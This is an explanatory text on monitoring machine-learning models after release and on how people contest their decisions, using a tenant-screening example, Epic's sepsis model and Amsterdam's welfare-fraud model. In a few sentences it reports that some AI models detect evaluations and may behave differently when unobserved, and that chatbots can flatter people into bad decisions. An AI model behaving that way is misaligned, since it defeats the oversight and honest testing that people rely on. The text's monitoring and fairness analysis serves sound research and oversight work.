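# Monitoring machine-learning models after release, and how people can question and contest their decisions

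## What can go wrong after release, and who can notice it

A machine-learning model is a computer program that works out its rules from examples. Suppose a company wants to predict which applicants for a flat will fall behind on the rent. Its engineers collect the records of past tenants, each with some facts (income, time in the current job, earlier evictions) and the known result: the tenant paid or did not. Training means adjusting the numbers inside the program, over and over, until its predictions fit those results about as well as the engineers can manage. Each piece of information that the model takes as input is a *feature*. For a new applicant the model produces a score, say a 23% chance of arrears, and a landlord turns the score into a decision by drawing a line somewhere, perhaps rejecting everyone above 20%. Chatbots also learn from examples, mostly of text, but they produce sentences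 instead of a score. (The tenant-screening model and its figures, here and below, are invented.)

*Post-deployment monitoring* means collecting and checking evidence about how a model behaves and affects people once it is in real use.

### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Engineers normally hold some records back from training, run the finished model on them and count its mistakes. A *false positive* is a case wrongly flagged, here an applicant who would have paid. A *false negative* is a case missed, here an applicant who passes and then stops paying. The test gives a fair estimate of both error rates as long as future applicants resemble the people in the old records.

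After release, a model often receives cases unlike those it was built and tested on. A company may build a model for scoring rental applicants on big-city tenants and then sell it in a university town, where many applicants have no income and their parents pay the rent. An employer may buy the same score to screen job candidates, a use that nobody tested. *Drift* is a change over time in the cases a model receives, or in how those cases relate to the outcome it predicts. For example, more applicants may be self-employed than before, or a short job history may stop being a warning sign because people now change jobs more often.

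Other problems are present from the first day but too small to detect in a test. Say the model wrongly rejects 6% of reliable applicants from one ethnic group and 3% from another. If the test data includes a hundred reliable applicants from each group, that is about six mistakes against three, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With ten thousand from each, it is about 600 against 300, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even a large test set can contain only a hundred people from a small minority.

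Generative models, which write text or make images, bring further difficulties. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that such a model can give different answers to the same input, and that controlled tests leave out most of the ways people will use it. They also cite cases of models detecting that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently outside tests. On security specifically, NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, in support of continuous monitoring and updating.

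### Faults, wrong decisions and ethical failures

One evening the link to the payroll database breaks, the software reads every missing income as zero, and the model rejects all applicants until morning. The rejection rate jumps to 100%, so anyone watching a chart of it will notice this technical fault.

A wrong decision about one person is much harder to notice. Suppose a model rejects an applicant, Ana, because of an eviction that belongs to another woman with the same name. The error doesn't visibly change any monitoring chart. Ana is probably the only person who could know that the record is false, and she can know it only if someone tells her that an eviction counted against her.

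An *ethical failure* occurs when a released model wrongs people, even if the software runs as designed. Suppose landlords used to evict tenants on housing benefit more readily than others who were equally late with the rent. A model trained on records of those evictions will reject benefit claimants more often than other applicants with the same payment history. Its predictions may fit the old records very well, so an accuracy test would miss the problem. Besides unequal treatment, ethical failures include unjustified refusals and manipulation, such as when a chatbot flatters someone into a bad decision.

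These problems can overlap. If name-matching fails mostly in communities where many people share a surname, repeated mistakes like Ana's are also unequal treatment, though no single applicant could tell.

### Who sees what

The *provider* develops the system and puts it on the market. Here it is the software company, which knows the training data and test results but may never learn what landlords do with the scores. The *deployer* uses the system on or for people. Here it is a letting agency, which sees its own applicants, its own decisions and, later, who paid, but cannot inspect the model or compare its results with other agencies'. The *user* is whoever operates the system, here a clerk at the agency. An *affected person* is someone about whom the model decides or whom its output harms, whether or not that person uses it. Ana is affected, although she never uses the software. A chatbot's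 user is often also the affected person, but if a chatbot invents a criminal record for a man, he is affected even if he has never used it.

Ana knows which information about her is false but sees only one decision, while the agency and the company have the numbers to look for a pattern but don't know her history as she does. Rao and colleagues found the same division in the literature on much larger systems, where developers of general-purpose models don't know how people are using them unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back. Deployers often have reasons not to share this information. Activity logs can contain personal data that the law forbids them to share without consent, contracts with business customers can block sharing, and publishing incidents invites lawsuits.

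Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that governments should collect and connect information about where companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. They reason that no single one of these can link a use of AI to its consequences.

### Where the evidence comes from

The most direct evidence of whether a model predicted arrears correctly is whether the tenant paid, which the agency learns only months later. It discovers false negatives when tenants it accepted stop paying, but it cannot discover false positives because rejected applicants never get the chance to pay. Dolin and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues cite, describe correct answers after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

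A faster method, which doesn't require waiting for outcomes, is to have people or a second model judge a sample of outputs. But human judges are expensive and cannot keep up with a large service, and reading real outputs can mean reading private conversations.

The remaining evidence comes from the people who use a model or are affected by its output. A *feedback channel* is any route by which people tell an organisation about that output, including ratings, reports, complaints and appeals. Google PAIR's *Let users give feedback*, a guide for product designers, lists the everyday forms: a thumbs up or down, hiding a recommendation, flagging it, or filling in a form. Ratings are plentiful and easy to collect, but a thumbs down gives no reason. A written report can give one, but people may not write it. A participant in one of NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or only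 the unhappy to answer. Dai and colleagues, also in the NIST study, add that people stay silent when reporting is too much trouble or when they do not know that they can.

An *appeal* is a formal request to review a particular decision. It yields better evidence than a rating because someone has to look at the case again. The *overturn rate*, the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers reverse, is easy to misread. Suppose 40 of 1,000 rejected applicants appeal and 20 win. The overturn rate is 50%, but that does not mean half of the 1,000 rejections were wrong, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal and people who have never heard of the procedure do not appeal. If the reviewers judged correctly, at least 20 rejections were mistakes, but the overturn rate does not show how many of the 960 people who did not appeal were wrongly rejected.

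### What Ana can do with a refusal

When her application is rejected, Ana clicks an unhappy face under the message. This feedback may improve the service one day, but it has no effect on her application.

She asks why, and the agency writes back that the model counted her income and a previous eviction against her. This is an *explanation*, which is information given to a person about why a model produced a particular output. The agency could instead have told her that she would have passed if her income had been €400 a month higher. That would be a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

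What Ana does next depends on which of the two explanations she received. *Recourse* means taking the past decision as correct and changing one's circumstances so that a future decision is favourable. Ana could take on extra shifts and apply again. *Contestation* means challenging a past decision as wrong and seeking to have it corrected. Ana could send proof that the eviction is not hers. The explanation about the €400 may be true, but it leads her to look for more work while the false eviction stays on her file. She can see that she has something to contest only if the explanation mentions the eviction.

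### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues held three online workshops in April and May 2025 for their study, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. One was for experts from US federal agencies, one was for invited participants from universities, industry and civil society, and a larger one drew 157 people. The team also reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team did the same with extracts from the papers. The team used the results to list six kinds of monitoring, each with its own difficulties.

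| Kind of monitoring | What it checks | Some reported difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Spotting drift; a shortage of reliable correct answers |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they intend |
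| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Systems that may behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Rules that change and differ from place to place |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on human wellbeing | Harms too thinly spread to show in single incident reports |

There is broad agreement that someone should monitor models after release, but practitioners lack trusted guidelines or standards for doing it. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one workshop participant said. Others did not know what to do after finding an anomaly, or who had the authority to act on it. Part of the difficulty is that useful measures vary by application. A figure that matters for tenant screening may mean nothing for a chatbot, so general tools are hard to build. Participants raised the widest range of complaints about human factors,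 which made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature. The team sees this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

This is evidence about what informed people find difficult, not a measure of how often monitoring fails. It mainly concerns generative AI, though the team considers the concepts relevant to other machine learning. The table has no separate row for ethical failures. Flattery by a chatbot comes under human factors, while a participant's question about whether some groups suffer more than their share of harm comes under large-scale impacts. Human-factors monitoring looks at people who interact with the system, so it does not clearly cover someone like Ana, who never does. The roles that NIST lists for the large workshop (hosting companies, deployers, outside evaluators, academics) do not include people affected by models' decisions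 about them.

Responsibility was still unsettled in the autumn. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" is superintelligence, the term that a September executive order told federal agencies to use in place of "AI", as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*)

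### What NIST recommends on feedback and appeals

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and two of its items directly concern feedback and appeals.

Item MEASURE 3.3 of NIST's *Measure* calls for processes that let users and affected communities "report problems and appeal system outcomes". Organisations should also build the results into the measures they use to evaluate the system. The reason given, which Ana's case illustrates, is that developers and deployers may be unable to see or recognise many of a system's effects. Suggested actions include analysing the type, rate and results of appeals, and measuring how many people know that a feedback channel exists. That last number matters because few complaints can mean either that people are satisfied or that they don't know the complaints page exists.

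MANAGE 4.1, in NIST's *Manage*, calls for plans to monitor AI systems after release, covering user input, "appeal and override", incident response and retiring systems. It doesn't set a deadline for answering an appeal or give a rejected applicant the right to one. Binding duties have to come from law, such as the EU's AI Act. NIST is also revising its AI Risk Management Framework, which includes MANAGE 4.1, under a 2025 White House plan that directs it to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other topics.

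Some deployers have turned the advice into their own rules. Under the State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026), whoever is responsible for an AI tool in a state agency should be able to promise that a human will see any problem a user flags and that repeated problems will lead to changes in the system. For higher-risk uses, users must be able to take a problem to a human who will review it and respond.

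### Four questions for every case

Hospitals, welfare offices, lenders and online platforms use different models and are subject to different laws, but the same questions apply to a failure at any of them.

- Who noticed the failure, and who else could have noticed it with the evidence they had?
- What did the organisation tell the affected person, and was it enough to reveal a mistake?
- What could that person do: give feedback, seek recourse, contest the decision, or nothing?
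- What changed as a result, for that person and for everyone else whom the model treated the same way?

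## Hospital sepsis alerts: detecting that a model's performance has changed

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection in which the body damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% rise in mortality. But in the early hours, doctors often cannot tell whether a patient has sepsis. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released a model meant to help doctors identify it. Every 15 minutes, the model uses the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts staff to consider sepsis.

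Epic is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, nurses and doctors are the users, and the patient is the affected person. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that many hospitals adopt such tools without first testing them on their own patients.

### What the Michigan researchers found in 2021

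Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospitals reviewed 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults, from December 2018 to October 2019, and compared the model's scores with what happened to each patient. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. With the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that it flags, was only 33%. Only 183 of the sepsis cases it flagged were ones in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case, as the study's co-author Karandeep Singh told Malcom in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

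Epic had reported much better results, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with Michigan's 0.63. The AUROC, the usual measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Singh traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, which identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, which is of little use to a doctor who hasn't recognised it. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later evaluation, using only data from before any treatment or medical test, in which the model did no better than a coin toss.

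Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true, but the model was already missing 67% of sepsis cases, and a higher threshold would have missed more.

### What nurses noticed in 2020

Nothing suggests that the model had ever worked better at Michigan, so its low accuracy there was not drift. Drift did occur when Covid-19 arrived. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts before and after each hospital's first Covid case. Three weeks before that case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. Alerts had risen by 43%, and the share of patients flagged had gone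 from 9% to 21%.

Nurses at Michigan reported too many alerts, and in April 2020 the hospital paused them. The researchers did not measure whether the model had become less accurate, and the nurses' reports don't show that it had. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and more of them may have needed an alert. But nurses had to deal with the extra alerts whether or not they were correct, and the hospitals had designed their response for bacterial infections, not for a new virus.

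### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which a hospital can train further on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

The best comparison comes from the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, because the old model kept running silently on the same patients after the switch. With each model's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new model's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old model's. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copies another's threshold may get far more or far fewer alerts than it expects. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their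 first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so usable alerts caught at most about 42% of all cases there.

Two other teams tested the second version in silent mode, calculating scores without showing them to staff. Dutta and colleagues tested it at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston and reported the results in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

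| Evaluation | Version | Hospital visits | AUROC | Cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2, locally tuned | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed in advance) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | 2, locally trained | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | 2, not adapted | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

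The second version catches more cases, but most of its alerts are still false. Its measured performance depends on how predictions are counted. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once. When they judged predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences. Performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues tried three definitions on the same patients, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

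### The same model, fewer correct alerts

The share of alerts that are right can also fall when the model has not changed. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning that it raises no alert for 90% of patients without sepsis. If 10% of the 1,000 patients on a ward have sepsis, the model flags 80 of the 100 with sepsis and 90 of the 900 without. So 80 of its 170 alerts, or 47%, are right.

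If only 2% have sepsis, the model flags 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis and 98 of the 980 without. Now 16 of 114 alerts are right, or 14%. In general, the share is

sensitivity × rate ÷ [sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)],

where "rate" is the share of patients who have sepsis. The Tufts figures fit this well. A sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a sepsis rate of 3.3% give about 14.5%.

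A hospital that tracks only the share of correct alerts could therefore retrain the model when the real change was in the patients. The nurses' complaint would still be justified, because false alerts would have risen from about one per true alert to about six. The remedy might be to change the alert threshold or how staff respond to alerts.

### Logging and comparing inputs

Monitoring starts with a log. For each score, the hospital records the time, the model version, the feature values, whether an alert appeared and what staff did about it, and later adds whether the patient developed sepsis. The simplest check is whether the logged inputs make sense. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports a computer scientist's account of a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before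 a researcher happened to notice. A model that received those results would have kept producing scores.

The next check is whether today's patients resemble those on whom the hospital tested the model. It needs no outcomes, so it is quick and cheap. A common measure is the Population Stability Index (PSI). The hospital divides a feature into groups, such as age bands, and calculates

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q),

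where p is a group's share of the earlier patients, q is its share of the current ones, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all groups. Suppose the shares of young, middle-aged and old patients were 30%, 40% and 30%, and are now 20%, 35% and 45%. The three terms are 0.041, 0.007 and 0.061, so the PSI is about 0.108.

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change, and 0.25 or more a change that requires action. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) argues that these limits have no statistical basis because they ignore the number of patients and of groups. It builds on a test by Yurdakul and Naranjo, which multiplies the PSI by nm ÷ (n + m), where n and m are the numbers of earlier and current patients. With three groups, the result would exceed 5.99 only about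 5% of the time if nothing had changed. The PSI in the example gives 5.4 for 100 earlier and 100 current patients, which could be chance. With 10,000 of each, the same PSI gives about 540, which is too large to put down to chance.

With 10,000 patients in each sample, even a PSI of 0.01 exceeds the test's limit, though a shift that small may not affect anyone's care. The second version of Epic's model has 66 features, so testing each at the 5% level would produce about three false alarms per round even if nothing had changed. Ba recommends correcting for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method.

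Input checks can show that patients have changed, but not whether predictions have become worse. In spring 2020, they would have shown a change that hospital staff already knew about. They can also miss a problem, such as a new treatment that changes the risk for patients who look the same in the data.

### Checking calibration and patient groups

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted risks match the observed rates. If it gives 500 patients a risk of about 10%, around 50 of them should develop sepsis. If only 25 do, the model is overestimating their risk. The AUROC would not show this, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and doubling every risk leaves the order unchanged.

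*Validation is not enough*, a July 2026 study of clinical AI after release, found that calibration tends to worsen early and recommends checking it repeatedly over a moving window of recent cases. The check fits a line to predicted and observed risks. A shift in the line's intercept means predictions have become too high or too low overall, while a change in its slope means they have become too extreme or not extreme enough.

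An Epic score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and found an average gap of 0.05 between predicted and observed risk. They describe this as the best match among their three definitions, but a gap of five percentage points is large when only 2.9% of patients have sepsis.

The hospital should then repeat the error counts for each patient group, because a good average can hide large differences. At Tufts, the AUROC was almost the same for patients under 34 (0.87) as for those aged 34 to 69 (0.86). Yet at the threshold used, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group and 59% in the older one. Among patients over 69 it caught 67%, but wrongly flagged about a third of those without sepsis. The youngest group had only 54 cases, and such small numbers need the statistical care that the next section describes for Amsterdam's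 welfare-fraud model. Results by race were similar at Tufts, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found no major gaps by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those that followed from different sepsis rates. One audit is not enough, because gaps between groups can change after release, which *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025) calls "fairness drift".

### Setting alarms and deciding what to do

Someone must decide how large a change calls for action. A clinical informaticist told Owens and colleagues that predictions "always" drift, with the seasons and even between Monday and Friday, so the informaticist's team sets limits that allow for normal variation. Limits that are too tight cause false alarms, as the sepsis alerts themselves do. If an unremarkable week has a 5% chance of crossing a limit, the hospital will get two or three false alarms a year from that measure alone. Dutta and colleagues calculated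 the AUROC weekly and detected no drift in nearly six months. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, suggests weekly or monthly reviews, plus an extra one after any incident, sudden shift or software update.

When a measure crosses its limit, the sensible first step is to look for a broken data feed, since retraining on faulty data would build the fault into the model. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a 2026 review on kidney disease, recommends starting with the smallest repair if the data are sound. The hospital first corrects the intercept and slope so that predicted risks match observed outcomes again, and retrains part or all of the model only if that fails. It can also restrict the model to wards where it still works, or withdraw it, as Michigan did when it paused its model in 2020 based on nurses' reports rather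 than a formal accuracy test.

Running a new or repaired model silently before switching it on is safer, but not always possible. The four health systems in the 2026 study could not silence both versions at once, because their staff relied on the alerts.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Checks of calibration and error rates rely on knowing who developed sepsis, but alerts can prompt treatment that prevents it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 50 would develop sepsis without treatment. Staff respond quickly, and antibiotics prevent 30 of those cases. The log will record 20 correct alerts and 80 false alarms, although 50 of the alerts were right. The model appears less accurate as staff prevent more cases, so a hospital could abandon a model that was helping to save lives. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports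 simulations in which a rise of 16 percentage points in the probability of treatment made the apparent share of correct alerts about 65% lower than the true one.

Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. A common definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection, which researchers infer from orders for antibiotics and a laboratory culture. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a patient whose organs are failing for another reason may count as a sepsis case, and the alert as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They also report that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch and that staff had already been receiving alerts from the old version, which is somewhat reassuring.

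A model can even do harm while its accuracy stays high. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive it, though they would have benefited most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, so its AUROC remains good.

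Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem:

- *Withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients.* This shows what happens without them, but once staff rely on the alerts, those patients may receive worse care.
- *Track deaths and other results directly.* These matter most to patients, but they also change with the seasons, with other treatments and with how far staff trust the alerts.
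- *Judge the model only on patients who did not receive the treatment.* *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that this can work if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics are otherwise alike. It fails if doctors treat the patients who look sickest for reasons that the record does not contain.
- *Estimate how many cases treatment prevented and add them back.* In the example, adding 30 prevented cases to the 20 observed ones restores the true figure of 50%. Ansari and colleagues recovered the true accuracy this way in their simulations. The hospital needs a reliable estimate of the treatment's effect, and no test can rule out that unrecorded differences between patients have distorted it.

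The last method does not yet suit Epic's model, because it handles only one prediction per patient or hospital visit, whereas the sepsis model makes a new one every 15 minutes. For now, a silent test before release gives the cleanest measurement, but it becomes less informative as patients and practice change.

### How many hospitals check

In January 2025, University of Minnesota researchers published an analysis of 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those that did, 61% had used their own data to check the models for accuracy, and 44% had used it to check for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

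In the association's 2024 survey, 82% of hospitals that used predictive AI checked at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, up slightly from 80% and 73% in 2023. The share that checked all or most of their models grew more, from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. Some 79% reported evaluating or monitoring models after installing them. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept AI in this year's questionnaire.

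These are hospitals' own reports, and about half of those asked in 2024 replied. "Monitoring" can also mean very little. One chief medical informatics officer told Owens and colleagues that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had begun by deciding to "check it once a year at least". The team interviewed 21 experts and found no example of a well-resourced, structured maintenance plan. Experts who described failures had nearly always discovered them by chance. Owens and colleagues suggest that some institutions have a reason not to look for failures, because the law does not always hold them liable for harm they did not know about. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which providers had a plan for surveillance after release for only 9% of AI health tools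 registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

### What clinicians can report and what patients can know

A sepsis alert is advice, so a nurse or doctor can override it, and many hospitals let staff mute further alerts for a while. *Keeping an Eye on AI* recommends treating IT tickets, reports of incidents and near misses, and clusters of overrides as warning signs. But an override may mean that the alert was wrong, that the doctor had already started treatment, or that the nurse had stopped reading alerts. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, a 2020 review, quotes a report on one system in which nurses ignored most alerts, so the software kept sending alerts about the same patients.

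Muting reduces the burden of alerts but can worsen performance. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think an early false alarm often mutes a later alert that would have been correct.

Staff can give their reasons in a written report, but they mostly report alerts that appeared. When the model misses a patient, there is no alert to override, and someone has to look up the old scores to find out that it failed.

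Patients are in a weaker position. In the four-system study the alerts went to health care practitioners, and the patient would have seen only what followed, such as a blood test or antibiotics. Ana at least received a refusal that she could question, whereas a patient whom the model misses receives no decision. The patient can complain that treatment came late, but to show that the model played a part she would need the log of her scores, which the hospital holds.

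## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: measuring unequal treatment in live use

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and decides whether to send it to the investigations department. Investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Payments may come late during the investigation. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

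In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to take over the caseworker's initial choice of which applications to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, and more of them ending in a real finding. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that it also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back. The city was both provider and deployer, and the applicants were the affected people.

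Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021. A court in The Hague had already ruled another national system, SyRI, unlawful in 2020. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a survey that recounts the ruling, found few independent evaluations of such systems in use. Smart Check is an exception, because the city gave the model's code and documents to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which investigated it with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

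### How the model chose applications

Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid features such as postcode that can stand in for ethnic background. The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which calculates each feature's contribution and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a score. A score above 0.56 marked an application as worth investigating.

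The engineers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was partly a matter of judgement. Like the landlords' eviction records in the first section, such labels can carry past bias into a model, even if ethnicity is not an input.

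### What welfare recipients' representatives objected to

The city consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all of them approved. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and advocates, did not approve. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) covers the council's part in the project.

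The council first heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that processing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also said that using year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory. Openresearch.amsterdam records a wider complaint that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control.

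The city removed age and some other variables, took more care to show that it was handling personal data responsibly, and continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree. The council's distrust was not unusual. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) summarises surveys of more than 3,200 people in the US and the UK, in which benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI in welfare decisions than other people were. Non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

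### Four measures of unequal treatment

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on about eleven months of recent applications. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as other applicants, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

"More likely to flag wrongly" can mean several things. Lighthouse calculated four measures for the first model:

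| Measure | What it asks | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | What share of the group does the model flag? | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | Of those who needed no investigation, what share does it flag? | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | Of those it flags, what share needed no investigation? | 33.3% | 39.6% |

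Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the fourth. For every 1,000 applicants in each group, the model flagged 530 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly, and 346 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants were therefore more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the flags on them were more often correct. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data deserved investigation by the city's standard, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants.

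When groups differ in this way, no imperfect model can make all the measures equal. The number of people wrongly flagged equals the false positive rate times the number who needed no investigation, and also equals the false discovery rate times the number flagged. If two groups have the same false positive rate, false discovery rate and share flagged, the share who needed no investigation must also be the same, unless the model makes no false positives at all. A more accurate model can sometimes narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it says that narrowing the gap in false positive rates is guaranteed to widen another gap.

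The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it saw an unfounded investigation as the harm and thought groups should bear it evenly. This choice is defensible, but it can leave blameless applicants in one group at greater risk of being wrongly flagged than those in another. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and the model wrongly flags 90 in each. The false positive share is 9% in both. But if 900 people in the first group and only 500 in the second made no mistake, a blameless applicant's risk is 10% in the first group and 18% in the second.

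### The correction

To remove the bias against people with non-Western nationalities, the engineers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had been in order and to Western applicants whose applications had not, and less weight to the other two combinations. This weakened the link the model could learn between suspicion and features associated with a non-Western nationality.

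It worked on the chosen measure, making the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. But the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else. The city did not notice the growing gap for parents because, as a spokesperson later confirmed, its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children.

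The analysts also measured the errors of the city's own caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In internal tests, the corrected model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a live trial.

### What the live pilot showed

Between spring and late summer 2023 the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias had reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at identifying those who warranted investigation.

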